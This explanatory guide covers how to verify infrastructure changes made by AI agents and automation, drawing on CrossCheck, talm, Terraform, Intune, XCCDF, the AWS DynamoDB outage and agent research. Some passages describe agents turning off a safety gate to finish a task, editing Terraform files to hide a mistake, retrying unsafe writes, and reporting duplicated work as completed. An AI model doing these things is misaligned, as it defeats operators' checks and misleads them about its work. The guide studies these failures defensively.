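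CrossCheck gathers five estimates of the traffic on each link and treats them as votes. For the link from X to Y, these are the counter at X, the counter at Y, the traffic that the demand input implies, the figure from the sum at X, and the figure from a similar sum at Y. Suppose both counters are broken and show zero, while the other three estimates correctly give 80. Zero gets two votes and 80 gets three, so CrossCheck uses 80. Krentsel and colleagues prove that this procedure always repairs the counters on a single faulty link, provided the demand, the routes and the other counters are correct apart from normal noise.

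CrossCheck gives the demand input a vote, even though that is the input being tested, because demand figures come from servers and not from router counters. If a bug makes the counters at both ends of a link wrong in the same way, the demand figure can provide a vote against them.

The sum at X depends on the readings for X's other links, which may be wrong too. Each of those five links has three candidate values (two counters and a demand figure), which makes 3⁵, or 243, possible combinations. CrossCheck tries 20 random combinations, groups results that lie within 5% of each other, and takes the average of the largest group as X's vote. The vote carries more weight if more of the 20 results fall in that group. CrossCheck then fixes the value of the link with the strongest support in the whole network and repeats the process for the rest, so that well-supported values gradually correct the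 doubtful ones near them.

Once every link has a repaired figure, CrossCheck tests the demand input against those figures. A link passes if the traffic implied by the demand is within 5.588% of its repaired figure. CrossCheck accepts the input if more than 71.4% of links pass, and raises an alarm otherwise.

It is reasonable to let more than a quarter of the links fail the test because of how errors spread. A faulty router mostly disturbs the links attached to it, whereas a wrong demand figure disturbs every link along the traffic's route. Scattered failures are therefore normal, and a rise in failures across the network suggests that the demand input is wrong.

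Both thresholds come from a two-week calibration on Google's network. The 5.588% is the margin that covered 75% of the differences between expected and measured traffic, and the 71.4% is just below the lowest share of passing links during those two weeks. Another network would need its own thresholds. Calibration requires a period when engineers are confident that the inputs are right. If the demand had been wrong throughout the two weeks, the thresholds would have been set loosely enough to accept the error.

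The test becomes more reliable as the network grows. Let p be the probability that a link passes when the demand is correct, Γ the share of links that must pass, and n the number of links. If links pass or fail independently, the probability of a false alarm is at most e^(−nD), where D = Γ ln(Γ/p) + (1 − Γ) ln((1 − Γ)/(1 − p)). With p at 0.75 and Γ at 0.714, D is about 0.0034, so the false alarm rate is at most about 72% for 100 links, 3.5% for 1,000 and one in 20 million for 5,000. Real links aren't independent because they share traffic, so these numbers illustrate the trend but don't predict actual error rates.

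Testing the topology is simpler. For each link, CrossCheck takes a majority vote among five signals. Two are the state of the physical connection at each end, two are whether each end is receiving the regular test messages that routers exchange, and the fifth is whether the repaired figures show any traffic on the link. When Krentsel and colleagues applied this vote to the outages in their study, it detected every wrong topology.

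### What CrossCheck detected

CrossCheck ran alongside Google's live network for four weeks as a shadow system, checking real inputs without being able to influence the controller. It raised no false alarms and detected the one wrong input known to have occurred. New code had counted demand twice in a copy of the demand database, and the figures stayed doubled for most of three days before someone noticed and reversed the release. The existing fixed tests had missed the error. Some capacity planning systems used that copy, but the controller didn't, so the error caused no outage.

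Detecting one error is weak evidence that CrossCheck works, especially when the error is so large. Doubling every demand figure should push nearly all links far outside a 5.588% margin. The absence of false alarms is more informative, because CrossCheck was working continuously with noisy live data. Krentsel and colleagues first had to adjust it, however. Some routers included packet headers in their byte counts while the demand figures excluded them, which produced a steady 2% difference. Traffic that left a data centre and came straight back also appeared in the counters but not in the demand. A company that compares two laptop databases should expect similar differences in definition and resolve them before treating a mismatch as an error.

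The simulations tested many errors that didn't come up in the trial. Krentsel and colleagues used recorded demand from Google's network and from two smaller research networks, Abilene in the United States and GÉANT in Europe. They calculated what the router counters should show, added realistic noise, and then corrupted either the demand or the counters at random.

When part of the demand was removed from Google's data, CrossCheck detected 74% of errors that amounted to 2–3% of total traffic and all errors of 5% or more. When some demand figures were raised and others lowered, so that the total stayed about the same, CrossCheck did only slightly worse on Google's network but noticeably worse on Abilene. Abilene has just 12 routers, so an increase and a decrease more often cancelled out on the same link.

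CrossCheck was then tested with correct demand data and corrupted counters. It raised no false alarms until more than 30% of the counters wrongly showed zero. With other patterns of damage, including faults that affected every counter on a router, the limit was about 25%. It tolerated much less damage to routing data, and false alarms began once more than 4% of routers failed to report their routes. Most of this resilience comes from the repair step. On GÉANT with 30% of the counters corrupted, CrossCheck raised a false alarm more than 90% of the time without repair and less than 2% of the time with it.

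Random corruption only partly represents real bugs, which can be systematic, and some errors cannot be detected from the counters. In another of the paper's small examples, 100 units of traffic travel from A to D and 100 from B to E, and every counter shows 100. If the demand input swaps the destinations, so that A sends to E and B sends to D, the expected readings are the same, so CrossCheck would accept the wrong input.

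Krentsel and colleagues tested CrossCheck with a conventional controller, not an AI agent. Bilal and colleagues caution against treating such results as results from AI agents, because a check may suit the task even if no one has shown that an agent works well with it. In the 185 sources they surveyed, the evidence on AI agents was fairly strong for reading data and diagnosing faults, but much less complete for changing configurations.

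### Why laptops offer fewer cross-checks

The swapped destinations resemble the inventory in which 60 laptops had left finance and 60 others were missing, so the totals agreed. Such coincidences should be uncommon on a large network, because each flow of traffic appears in dozens of counters. Laptop settings leave far fewer traces. One laptop's SMBv1 setting can't be inferred from another's, so a missing value can't be calculated from the other 1,999 machines in the way that subtracting 120 from 200 recovered the 80. Krentsel and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that their approach could extend to other systems whose parts naturally constrain one another, but a fleet of laptops mostly lacks such constraints.

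The mark for a drained router is the closest thing on Google's network to a department label, and the same paper describes it as hard to validate. The mark records a decision, and engineers may decide to drain a working router before maintenance, so a router's ability to carry traffic doesn't prove the mark wrong. Similarly, a laptop works equally well whichever department it belongs to, so no measurement of the laptop can show which department is correct.

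The paper suggests attaching a reason to every drain, so that software can test the reason. If a router is drained because of a bad connection to its neighbour, for example, the software can examine that connection. A company could do something similar with its inventory. An entry that reads "finance, because issued to this employee in March" would let the company check whether the employee still has the laptop and still works in finance.

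The company can also check the inventory against its other records. Payroll records show who works in finance, sign-in records show who last used each laptop, and the office Wi-Fi logs the machines that connect, including any that the inventory lacks. Together, these sources would probably reveal most of the 160 errors. But agreement between two databases is weak evidence that they are correct if one copies from the other. If the inventory imports departments from payroll every night, a mistake in payroll will appear in both.

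Disagreement between sources is also harder to interpret than it is on a network. A contractor may do finance work without being on the payroll, and an IT technician may have been the last person to sign in to a finance laptop. Google could measure how far its counters normally differ and set a margin, but a margin can't settle which department a laptop belongs to, so someone has to ask.

Krentsel and colleagues propose in the 2024 paper that when data fails such a test, the system should either return temporarily to the previous input or alert an engineer. They leave the choice to the operator. Returning to yesterday's finance list would help if last night's export had failed, but not if the list had been out of date since 60 laptops changed hands in the spring.

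The company has an easier job than Google in one respect, because its agent can change some laptops and leave others for later, whereas a controller needs a map of the whole network before it can choose routes. The company can therefore use the input test as a verification gate for each laptop. The agent changes a laptop if the sources agree and the laptop has reported in the past day, and a person looks into the rest. The company should keep a list of the laptops it held back and work through it. Otherwise those laptops will end up like the 100 missing ones, with SMBv1 still on and no check covering them.

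## Reading the device back and comparing it with the record

Suppose the company has corrected its finance list, which again contains 2,000 laptops, and at 23:00 the agent's tool reports that the SMBv1 job succeeded. That message may mean only that the management server accepted the commands, or that the laptops received them. To find out how the laptops are now configured, the company has to read their settings, which takes eight steps.

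1. Save the state before the change. At 19:45, software reads each laptop's settings and stores them where the agent can't edit them.
2. Let the agent apply the change, and log every command it sends. The log is the evidence of the requested state.
3. Wait until the change has had time to take effect, including any restart.
4. Read the settings from the laptop itself, ignoring the tool's success message.
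5. Put the saved reading, the new reading and the change record into one form, so that "off" looks the same in all of them.
6. Compare the new reading with what the record allows.
7. Sort each difference.
8. Give the laptop a verdict.

Steps 4 to 8 look like this in pseudocode:

```
for each laptop in the record:
    before = one_form(reading saved at 19:45)
    after  = one_form(new reading from the laptop)
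    wanted = copy of before, with the record's values written over it

    for each setting in wanted or after:
        if wanted[setting] or after[setting] is unreadable:
            sort as UNREADABLE
        else if after[setting] equals wanted[setting]:
            if the record names it, sort as EXPECTED AND PRESENT
        else if the record names the setting:
            sort as EXPECTED BUT MISSING
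        else if the record does not tolerate the change:
            sort as PRESENT BUT NOT AUTHORISED

    if anything is MISSING or NOT AUTHORISED:  verdict = fail
    else if anything is UNREADABLE:            verdict = unknown
    else:                                      verdict = pass
```

The line that builds "wanted" implements the record's last row, "everything else unchanged", by starting from the 19:45 reading and overwriting only the two settings the agent may alter. If a laptop doesn't answer, all its settings are unreadable and the verdict is unknown.

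Step 5 causes many wrong verdicts. For the server component of SMBv1, "off" is "False" in the output of the status command and 0 in the registry. For the client component, it is 4, the number Windows uses for a disabled driver. A check that compares the raw text will raise false alarms. Missing entries are more dangerous. If SMBv1 is installed and nobody has ever changed the server setting, the registry has no entry for it, and Windows treats that as on. A script that reads "no entry" as "off" will wrongly pass these laptops.

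The software must also distinguish a missing entry from one it couldn't read. A script without permission to open part of the registry may return an empty result, which looks just like a missing entry.

### Comparing with the request and with the record

One laptop could give these results:

| Setting | At 19:45 | Change record | Sent by the agent | New reading | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
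| SMBv1 server component | On | Off | Off | Off | Expected and present |
| SMBv1 client component | On | Off | Nothing | On | Expected but missing |
| Firewall | On | Unchanged | Off | Off | Present but not authorised |
| SMBv3 | On | Unchanged | Nothing | No answer | Unreadable |

The agent sent two settings and the laptop applied both. A check that compares the laptop only with the state the agent requested therefore finds that both match, and passes the laptop. It doesn't cover the client component, because the agent didn't request that change, and it counts the disabled firewall as a success. Such a check is less useful the worse the agent's choice of settings, because the laptop is compared with the agent's own mistakes.

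The company should still keep the log of requests. If the agent sent "off" but the client component is on, a technician should examine the laptop. If the agent never sent the change, the fault lies with the agent. The log also contains failed attempts, such as the earlier one on SMBv3.

An unauthorised change found on the device may not have come from the agent, because a technician or an automatic update could have changed the firewall between 19:45 and the new reading. If the log contains a command to turn the firewall off, the cause is clear. Even if there is no such command, the agent may still be responsible, because a command can have effects that aren't stated in its text.

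### Talm's five gates

Talos Linux is an operating system for servers that run Kubernetes. Cozystack's *Talm* describes a tool that collects details of each Talos server, such as its disks and network connections, and uses them to fill in configuration templates. Talm doesn't use AI, but an AI agent could run its commands as easily as a person could.

"talm apply" sends new settings to a server, and "talm upgrade" installs a different version of Talos. Cozystack's *Apply-time safety gates* documents five checks around these commands.

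| Gate | When it runs | On by default? | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource check | Before new settings | Yes | The disks and network links named in the settings with those on the server |
| Drift preview | Before new settings | Yes | The server's current settings with the new ones |
| Read-back | After new settings | No | The settings on the server with those talm sent |
| Path check | Before an upgrade | Yes | The server's version with those from which Talos can move to the target |
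| Version check | After an upgrade | Yes | The running version with the target |

The resource check catches typing errors. If the new settings refer to a network link that the server doesn't have, talm stops and lists the links that exist. It allows virtual links that the same change will create. Settings can also describe the Talos install disk instead of naming it. Talm stops if no disk fits the description, but if several do, it only prints a warning and the installer takes the first.

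The drift preview prints the pending changes but never stops them. Its most useful lines are the deletions, which show settings left behind by an earlier change, such as an entry for a network link that the server no longer uses. The preview protects a server only if someone reads the output, and an agent working unattended might not act on it. When talm connects without authentication to a server in maintenance mode, it can't read the current settings, so it prints that the preview is unavailable and continues.

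The read-back is the closest of the five to the procedure above. After Talos reports success, talm reads the settings from the server again and compares them with what it sent. This is meant mainly to catch settings that were dropped or changed back. Talos may silently discard a field it doesn't recognise, or it may accept a setting that one of its own control programs then reverts. Talos reports success in both cases, so only a second reading reveals the fault.

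Despite this, the read-back is off by default. Talos rewrites a few fields after every change, including timestamps and the hashes that identify certificates. Without a list of fields to ignore, the comparison would report these as mismatches on healthy servers. A company that uses talm could write such a list, like the row for tolerated side effects in the SMBv1 record. But ignoring all certificate fields would also hide a change in which certificates the server trusts.

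Even when an administrator turns on the read-back, talm performs it only for changes applied in its no-restart mode. In automatic mode, Talos restarts the server if the change requires it, which would cut the connection during the read-back. Talm also skips the read-back for changes that Talos stores for later and for trial changes that Talos reverses automatically. Changes that need a restart, like the one to SMBv1's client component, therefore get no read-back from talm and need a separate check once the server is running again.

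The version check detects upgrades that have been rolled back. Sidero Labs' *upgrading talos* explains that Talos keeps the previous system image when it installs a new one, and returns to it if the new version fails to boot. This keeps the server running, but the upgrade command may already have reported success. If an administrator upgrades a server from version 1.12 to 1.13 and the new version doesn't boot, the server comes back healthy on 1.12, and the command's result doesn't show the rollback. Talm waits 90 seconds by default, then checks which version the server is running and reports the mismatch.

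Talm compares only the first two parts of the version number. If an upgrade from 1.13.1 to 1.13.2 fails in the same way, both versions count as 1.13 and the check passes. This matters for security patches, which often arrive as small releases of this kind. Talm also can't make the comparison if the administrator identified the new image by its digest, a code computed from the image's contents, because it can't read a version number from the digest.

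An unwanted downgrade passes the version check for a different reason. The check compares the server with the requested version, and the request itself is wrong. The target version often comes from a settings file that someone may have forgotten to update. If the file still names 1.11 while the server runs 1.13, talm would install 1.11, read 1.11 from the server and find a match. It would then write 1.11 into the server's configuration file, so the mistake would remain after the command finished.

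The path check exists partly to catch this. Before an upgrade, it checks the server's version and the target against Talos's own compatibility rules, which allow a downgrade of at most one minor version (the second number). Talm therefore blocks a downgrade from 1.13 to 1.11, but an accidental downgrade from 1.13 to 1.12 passes both gates. A change record that listed 1.13 as the only permitted version would catch it, because the record would include what the administrator wanted as well as what Talos can do.

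If talm can't read a server's version before an upgrade, it reports this and lets the upgrade continue. Cozystack argues that an unreachable server is a weaker reason to stop an upgrade than the bad version change the check is meant to prevent. This is defensible when an administrator is watching, but if an unattended agent were running the upgrade, I would have talm stop it.

Administrators and agents can both turn off each gate with its own command-line option. If a gate blocks a command, an agent may repeat the command with that gate turned off to finish its task. The command log would show this if someone compared it with the record.

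### An empty Terraform plan

Terraform manages cloud systems from text files that describe the servers, networks and databases a team wants. Its plan command reads the real objects by default, compares them with the files and lists the actions that would make the two match, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. Teams mostly use it to preview a change, but the list should be empty after the change is made, so the command can also serve as a check. Ping Identity's *Verifying Deployed Configuration* recommends running it on a schedule and expecting an empty plan each time.

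With the option "-detailed-exitcode", Terraform returns 0 if the plan is empty (pass), 2 if it contains changes (fail) and 1 if an error occurred (unknown). Without the option, Terraform returns 0 whenever the plan completes, even if it contains changes, so a scheduled job that checks only for 0 would pass every completed plan.

Two other options can make a plan show fewer differences than actually exist. "-refresh=false" saves time by not reading the real objects first, so Terraform ignores any changes made outside Terraform. "-target" limits the plan to chosen objects and whatever they depend on, and HashiCorp warns that using it routinely can lead to undetected drift. The company should therefore specify the exact command for the check and not let the agent choose the options.

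An empty plan also covers only the objects that Terraform manages. If an agent creates an extra server through the cloud provider's command line, Terraform has no entry for it, and the plan stays empty. To cover more, Ping Identity suggests "check" blocks, which are statements in Terraform's files about settings that Terraform doesn't manage. If a statement is false, Terraform produces a warning, but a job that reads only the exit code might miss it.

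A more basic weakness is that the files describe whatever their last editor wanted. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Run a refresh-only operation*, the reader changes an object by hand, updates Terraform's stored state, and then edits the files to match. The next plan shows no differences. This is the right procedure when the team wants to keep a manual change, but an agent that can edit the files could hide any mistake the same way. The check should therefore use the version of the files that someone approved for this change.

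Terraform also raises false alarms. HashiCorp's *Terraform Run Succeeds but Infrastructure Drift Appears in Subsequent Plans* describes a customer whose changes succeeded but whose later plans kept listing differences. Terraform had automatically selected a newer version of its provider, the plug-in that connects it to a particular cloud. Some settings relied on default values, and others held an empty string instead of "null", Terraform's word for no value. The plans were empty once the plug-in was kept at one version, the defaults were written out and "null" was used consistently. This was a failure of step 5, and the settings themselves needed no repair.

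### Detect, repair and detect again in Intune

For the finance laptops, the company might use Microsoft Intune, a service for managing devices. An Intune remediation consists of a detection script and a repair script. The detection script returns 1 if it finds a problem. If it does, Intune runs the repair script and then the detection script again. Microsoft's *Automate issue resolution using remediation scripts* gives the example of a stopped print service, which the detection script finds and the repair script restarts.

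The second detection does read the device back, and Intune records its result separately from the repair script's own report of success. Microsoft's *deviceHealthScriptRunSummary resource type* lists a separate total for devices on which the repair script "executed successfully but failed to resolve the detected issue". It also lists totals for devices where detection produced an error, hasn't run yet or doesn't apply. Someone who reads all the totals can distinguish healthy laptops from ones that Intune hasn't tested.

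However, the same detection script checks both whether a laptop needs repair and whether the repair worked. If it reads only SMBv1's server component, the laptop will pass the second check with the client component still on. Microsoft's *Remediations* tells administrators not to put restart commands in either the detection or the repair script, so the laptop may not have restarted before the second check. If that check reads only the registry, it can give a false pass, as with the laptop that never restarted in the earlier example. The detection script should also test whether the client driver is running.

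A detection script can also fail but appear to have succeeded. Only exit code 1 triggers a repair, and Microsoft notes that empty output produces a result of no issue found. It is safer for the script to report the values it read, and for the company to count a laptop as correct only if those values arrived and match the record.

Microsoft's guidance on Secure Boot, the feature that checks a computer's startup software, includes a similar script that detects problems but doesn't repair them. It collects certificate settings from the registry, the time of the last restart and relevant entries from the event log, and administrators can export the results for all their laptops. The company checking its laptops could write a script like this for SMBv1, but it couldn't return every setting on a laptop, because Intune limits the output to 2,048 characters. To test "everything else unchanged", the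 script would have to return a short code computed from each group of settings, which the company could compare with codes saved at 19:45. If a code had changed, the company would know which group to examine.

When an Intune script runs repeatedly, a laptop reports during the first six days only if its result changes, and on the seventh day it reports regardless. A few days without a report may therefore mean that the result is unchanged or that the laptop is switched off. A script that runs once reports as soon as it finishes, so it is better suited to checking a device after a change.

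Repeated runs can also overwrite useful results. On Microsoft's forum, Eric_H (2023, *Device Remediation status misleading*) complained that Intune's second daily run replaced "Issue Fixed" with "Not Run" on all 100 devices in an example. This is one administrator's account from three years ago, and Intune may have changed since. Saving the result of each run avoids the problem.

### Verdicts beyond pass and fail

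Organisations that audit computers against security checklists have long needed more results than pass and fail. The *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines nine results for testing a rule on a machine. For the finance laptops, these could mean the following.

| XCCDF result | Example on a finance laptop |
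|---|---|
| Pass | Both SMBv1 components are off |
| Fail | The client component is still on |
| Error | The script lacked permission to read the registry |
| Unknown | The script returned text that the checking tool couldn't interpret |
| Not applicable | The rule is for Windows and the laptop is a Mac |
| Not checked | The tool has no working test for the client component |
| Not selected | The company left the rule out of this checklist |
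| Informational | The script collected the time of the last restart, with no right answer |
| Fixed | The client component was on, and someone or something then turned it off |

The "unknown" verdict in the pseudocode covers both "error" and "unknown" here. The distinction mainly helps whoever repairs the check, since an error calls for different permissions and an unknown calls for a better way of interpreting the output.

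XCCDF also has rules for combining results. If a laptop has to meet several conditions, one failure makes the combined result a failure. If nothing failed, an unknown or an error prevents a pass. The pseudocode puts its verdicts in the same order. However, a pass combined with "not checked" is still a pass. If the server component passes and the tool has no test for the client component, the laptop passes as a whole. A company that wants every condition tested has to treat "not checked" as unknown.

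The same choice affects the score. In XCCDF's standard scoring, errors and unknowns lower the score because they count as tests the machine didn't pass. Tests marked "not checked" or "not applicable" are left out of the calculation. A machine with eight passes, one failure and one unknown among ten equally weighted rules scores 80%. If the tool records the unknown as "not checked", the score rises to 89% without any new information about the machine.

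The score counts "fixed" as a pass, but the definition of "fixed" doesn't require anyone to test the machine again after the repair. For changes made by an AI agent, the company should accept "fixed" only after reading the machine's configuration again.

People can overrule a result, but XCCDF requires each override to record the old result, the new one, the reason, the time and the name of the person responsible. In NIST's example, an auditor corrects a false alarm by changing a failure to a pass, because a registry key had stricter protection than the test was designed to recognise. Adding an override also invalidates any digital signature already on the results, so nobody can alter a signed result unnoticed.

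### The laptops that do not answer

XCCDF scores one machine at a time, but the same arithmetic applies to a fleet. Suppose that after the change, 1,880 of the 2,000 laptops respond to the check, of which 1,860 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| Result of the reading | Laptops | Share of the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,860 | 93.0% |
| Wrong | 20 | 1.0% |
| No answer | 120 | 6.0% |

The company's dashboard shows 98.9%, which is 1,860 correct laptops divided by the 1,880 that answered. The fleet has 2,000 laptops, so only 93.0% are confirmed correct. Assuming the 1,880 readings are right, the true share could be anywhere from 93.0% to 99.0%, depending on how many of the 120 laptops that didn't answer are correct.

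The dashboard's figure is within that range, but close to the top. For 98.9% to be true of the whole fleet, about 119 of the 120 laptops that didn't respond would have to be correct. That is unlikely, because whatever keeps a laptop from responding to the check has often also kept it from receiving the change, as with a laptop that has been in someone's bag since 18:00.

The agent's log can narrow the range. Suppose 90 of the silent laptops were off all evening and had SMBv1 on when they last reported. It is still on unless someone else has changed it. At most 30 of the silent laptops can then be correct, which lowers the upper limit to 1,890 out of 2,000, or 94.5%. The 90 should stay marked as unknown until someone reads their settings, but the company shouldn't plan as if most of them were correct.

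The other 30 received the change and then went offline. Some of their owners may have closed the lid, but the change could also have broken a laptop's network connection or stopped it from starting. The dashboard would not show such failures. If the 20 laptops known to be wrong also went offline, its figure would rise from 98.9% to 100%, while the confirmed share stayed at 93.0%. The dashboard's figure is therefore a poor basis for a verification gate, because it can improve when laptops break. The company should always divide by the number of laptops in the record and show the number offline next to the result.

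It also shouldn't fill the gaps with old readings from a central database, because a reading from before the change can't confirm the change.

Most laptops that haven't reported will come back online the next morning, and the check should read them then. However, Microsoft says that Intune runs a missed scheduled remediation as soon as possible once a laptop is back online, so a finance employee who opens a laptop at 09:00 could receive a change whose authorisation ended at midnight. To prevent this, the company can withdraw the repair script at midnight and leave only the detection script in the package. Laptops that return with SMBv1 still on then go into a new change record. If a laptop still hasn't reported after a week or two, someone should contact its owner, since it may be lost, retired or running broken reporting software.

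## Choosing when to check and how long the result holds

Even if a laptop responds to every check, the company can misjudge its state by checking too early or relying on an old result. Suppose the agent turns off both SMBv1 components on a laptop at 21:00 and the restart finishes at 21:06. A check at 21:03 finds the client component still running and raises a false alarm. A check at 21:10 correctly passes the laptop. At 22:30 an old policy turns SMBv1 back on, so a manager who reads the 21:10 result at midnight wrongly believes SMBv1 is still off.

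The first check ran too early. The second ran at a sensible time, but the manager relied on it for too long.

### The DynamoDB disruption of October 2025

Both errors contributed to an AWS outage that began late on 19 October 2025 and lasted into the next afternoon. The software at fault was conventional automation, not an AI agent, but like an agent it changed settings and acted on checks without waiting for a person. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events in US Pacific time.

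DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Customers' software finds it through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the Planner periodically writes a plan listing which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and in what proportions. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations and write the plans into DNS, so updates continue if one copy fails.

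1. One Enactor picked up a plan and confirmed that it was newer than the last plan applied. It made this check only once, at the start.
2. The Enactor then met unusually long delays and had to retry its update for several DNS names.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
4. The second Enactor began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
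5. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and wrote its old plan over the newer one.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. At 23:48 DynamoDB's main name lost all its addresses.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They traced the fault to DNS by 00:38 and restored all the records by 02:25.

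The Enactors had some protection against interfering with one another. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained in a talk, machine-transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that each DNS name had a lock recording which Enactor could currently write to it. An update went through only if the lock was still in the state the Enactor expected. This confirmed whose turn it was to write, but not that the plan was still the newest. Howard also showed that a DNS query during the outage would have returned no addresses and no error, so a check that looked only for errors would have passed.

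*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the fault in TLA+, a language for describing a system so that software can explore the possible orders of its steps. The fault couldn't occur in the first version of the model, which treated an Enactor's work as one indivisible action. It appeared when a later version split that work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

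Later that morning, some health checks ran too early. The DynamoDB failure had disrupted the launch of new virtual servers, and by 06:21 a backlog was delaying the network settings those servers needed. A separate health-check system for AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic across servers, tested new servers before their settings had fully spread. As a result, some healthy machines failed, passed the next test and then failed again. Each failure removed machines from DNS until they next passed.

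This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic response that took capacity out of service in whole locations. Some applications no longer had enough capacity for their traffic. At 09:36 engineers turned off the automatic response, and all the healthy machines could return to service.

AWS stopped the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks. This reduces the damage from a false alarm, but the health checks could still run too early.

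### The gap between check and action in agents

Security researchers call the first Enactor's error "time of check to time of use". AI agents are prone to it because they often read something, spend several seconds deciding what to do, and then act as though nothing has changed.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in agent tasks. They selected the 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two tool calls from an existing set covering banking, Slack, travel and office work. They manually labelled 56 of these as vulnerable because an early step reads something that a later step assumes is unchanged.

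Researchers tested three defences on an agent running GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The third defence merged risky pairs into single tools, so the model no longer paused to reason between the two steps. With all three defences in place, the average gap between the steps fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

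Lilienthal and Hong also report that the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, and both are probably far too low if the monitor did the counting. The shorter gap is the more convincing result.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. All ten agents made this kind of mistake in at least some of the 14 test cases. They then added defences to one agent that had failed in every case. A warning in its instructions made no measurable difference, but software that watched the page and stopped the action if anything had changed prevented every failure in ten runs of each case. The software shortened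 the gap between checking the page and acting from roughly 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only these two papers on the problem. Neither covers laptops or routers, but the remedy is easy to apply to them too. The software that sends the agent's command should repeat the important checks just before sending it, since telling the agent to be careful doesn't seem to help.

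An agent can also rely on a reading long after taking it, because old readings stay in the text that the model works from. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, gave agents 40 questions about files and changed the relevant facts as soon as the agent had read them. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 correctly, or 26 with an alert that a file had changed. It answered all 40 correctly when software either updated the old readings or removed them and made the agent read the file again. The files changed at the worst moment in every task, so the failure rate in ordinary work should be much lower. But if a manager asks the agent at midnight whether the finance laptops are correct, the agent may well answer from what it read at 21:10, so the question should trigger a new reading.

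### Making the write conditional

Checking again just before the write shortens the gap, but a conditional write can close it. The agent's software sends the new value with a condition, and the system that stores the setting tests the condition and, only if it is true, writes the value in the same indivisible step. If DNS had accepted the first Enactor's plan only when no newer plan was in place, the old plan could not have overwritten the new one.

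Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested several ways of carrying out sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or revoking a user's access. They used a real database and had another program change the data at the worst moment. A separate check followed by an ordinary write produced an unsafe result in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing without a check. Conditional writes produced no unsafe results, provided the condition covered the danger.

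The separate check did far better when the other program made its changes at random times, with unsafe results in at most 0.2% of attempts. It is therefore a reasonable defence against changes that fall in the gap by chance, but not against an attacker who can time a change to fall there.

The simplest condition allows the write only if the version number, which rises with every change, is still the one the agent read. The condition can instead name the facts that make the write safe. For a finance laptop, the two conditions might work as follows.

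| What changes after the agent reads the laptop | Condition: the laptop's version number is the same | Condition: nobody is signed in and nothing has used SMBv1 for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| New virus definitions arrive | Blocks the write | Allows the write |
| A scanner sends a document over SMBv1 | Blocks the write | Blocks the write |
| The laptop's owner moves from finance to sales | Allows the write | Allows the write |

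Version numbers block many harmless changes. In trials by Zheng and colleagues, version numbers stopped 80% of the writes that would have been safe despite a change elsewhere in the data, while conditions on named facts stopped none of them. But in five extra scenarios, each with a danger that nobody had listed, conditions on named facts failed every time. Version numbers caught the danger in three of these scenarios and missed it in the two where the relevant change was in a different table, like the owner's move in the inventory.

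Windows laptops change all evening, so requiring an unchanged version number for the whole laptop would block much of the SMBv1 job. It is better to check the preconditions in the change record. If the company can't attach a condition to a laptop setting, it can run the test and the write in one script on the laptop, which leaves perhaps a fraction of a second between them.

The agent shouldn't supply the version number itself. Three small models sometimes gave a different number from the one they had been shown, and occasionally it matched the new version by chance. Unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of cases when the models supplied the number, and in none when the software around the model recorded it at the time of the reading.

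The information an agent receives after a blocked write also affects whether it tries again. When Zheng and colleagues told small models only that the version had changed, and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried the unsafe write in 48.2% of cases. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, they retried in 1.6% of cases.

### Waiting for evidence that the change has finished

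A fixed wait, like talm's 90 seconds after an upgrade, is easy to set up, but it is too short for a slow device and wastes time on a fast one. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured what happens when agents check too early, using simulated services for tasks such as billing customers and deploying software. In some runs, a request timed out but still took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it.

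The agents typically checked the service, found no sign of the request and sent it again. Six leading models carried out the action twice in 56% of these runs. When the request had already taken effect and only the reply was lost, they repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because an immediate check gave the right answer.

More careful reading can't fully solve this. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost. An agent that eventually resends a lost request will therefore also resend a delayed one, if the delay is long enough. Waiting solves the problem only if the longest possible delay is known. With the 90-second delay, waiting 120 seconds before reading again gave the right result in 99% of runs, but waiting 60 seconds did so in only 43%. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait succeeded in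 only 84% of runs.

A better remedy is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the service carries it out only once even if several copies arrive. When agents sent a delayed request again with its original key, none of the 432 cases produced a duplicate. Turning off SMBv1 twice does no harm, but a second restart could interrupt someone who has just signed in. A delayed command could also undo a correction that a technician made in the meantime.

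The agents' own reports gave little warning. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Before running a post-change check, the company should wait for evidence that the change has taken effect. Hou and Yang (*VeraRAN*, 2026) found that mobile network equipment can accept a command before applying it. They conclude that any step that depends on the command should wait for direct evidence that the device has applied it, or for an event that can only happen afterwards. In their study of an AI planner, 28.8% of plans whose individual commands were valid could put the network into an unsafe state because of timing.

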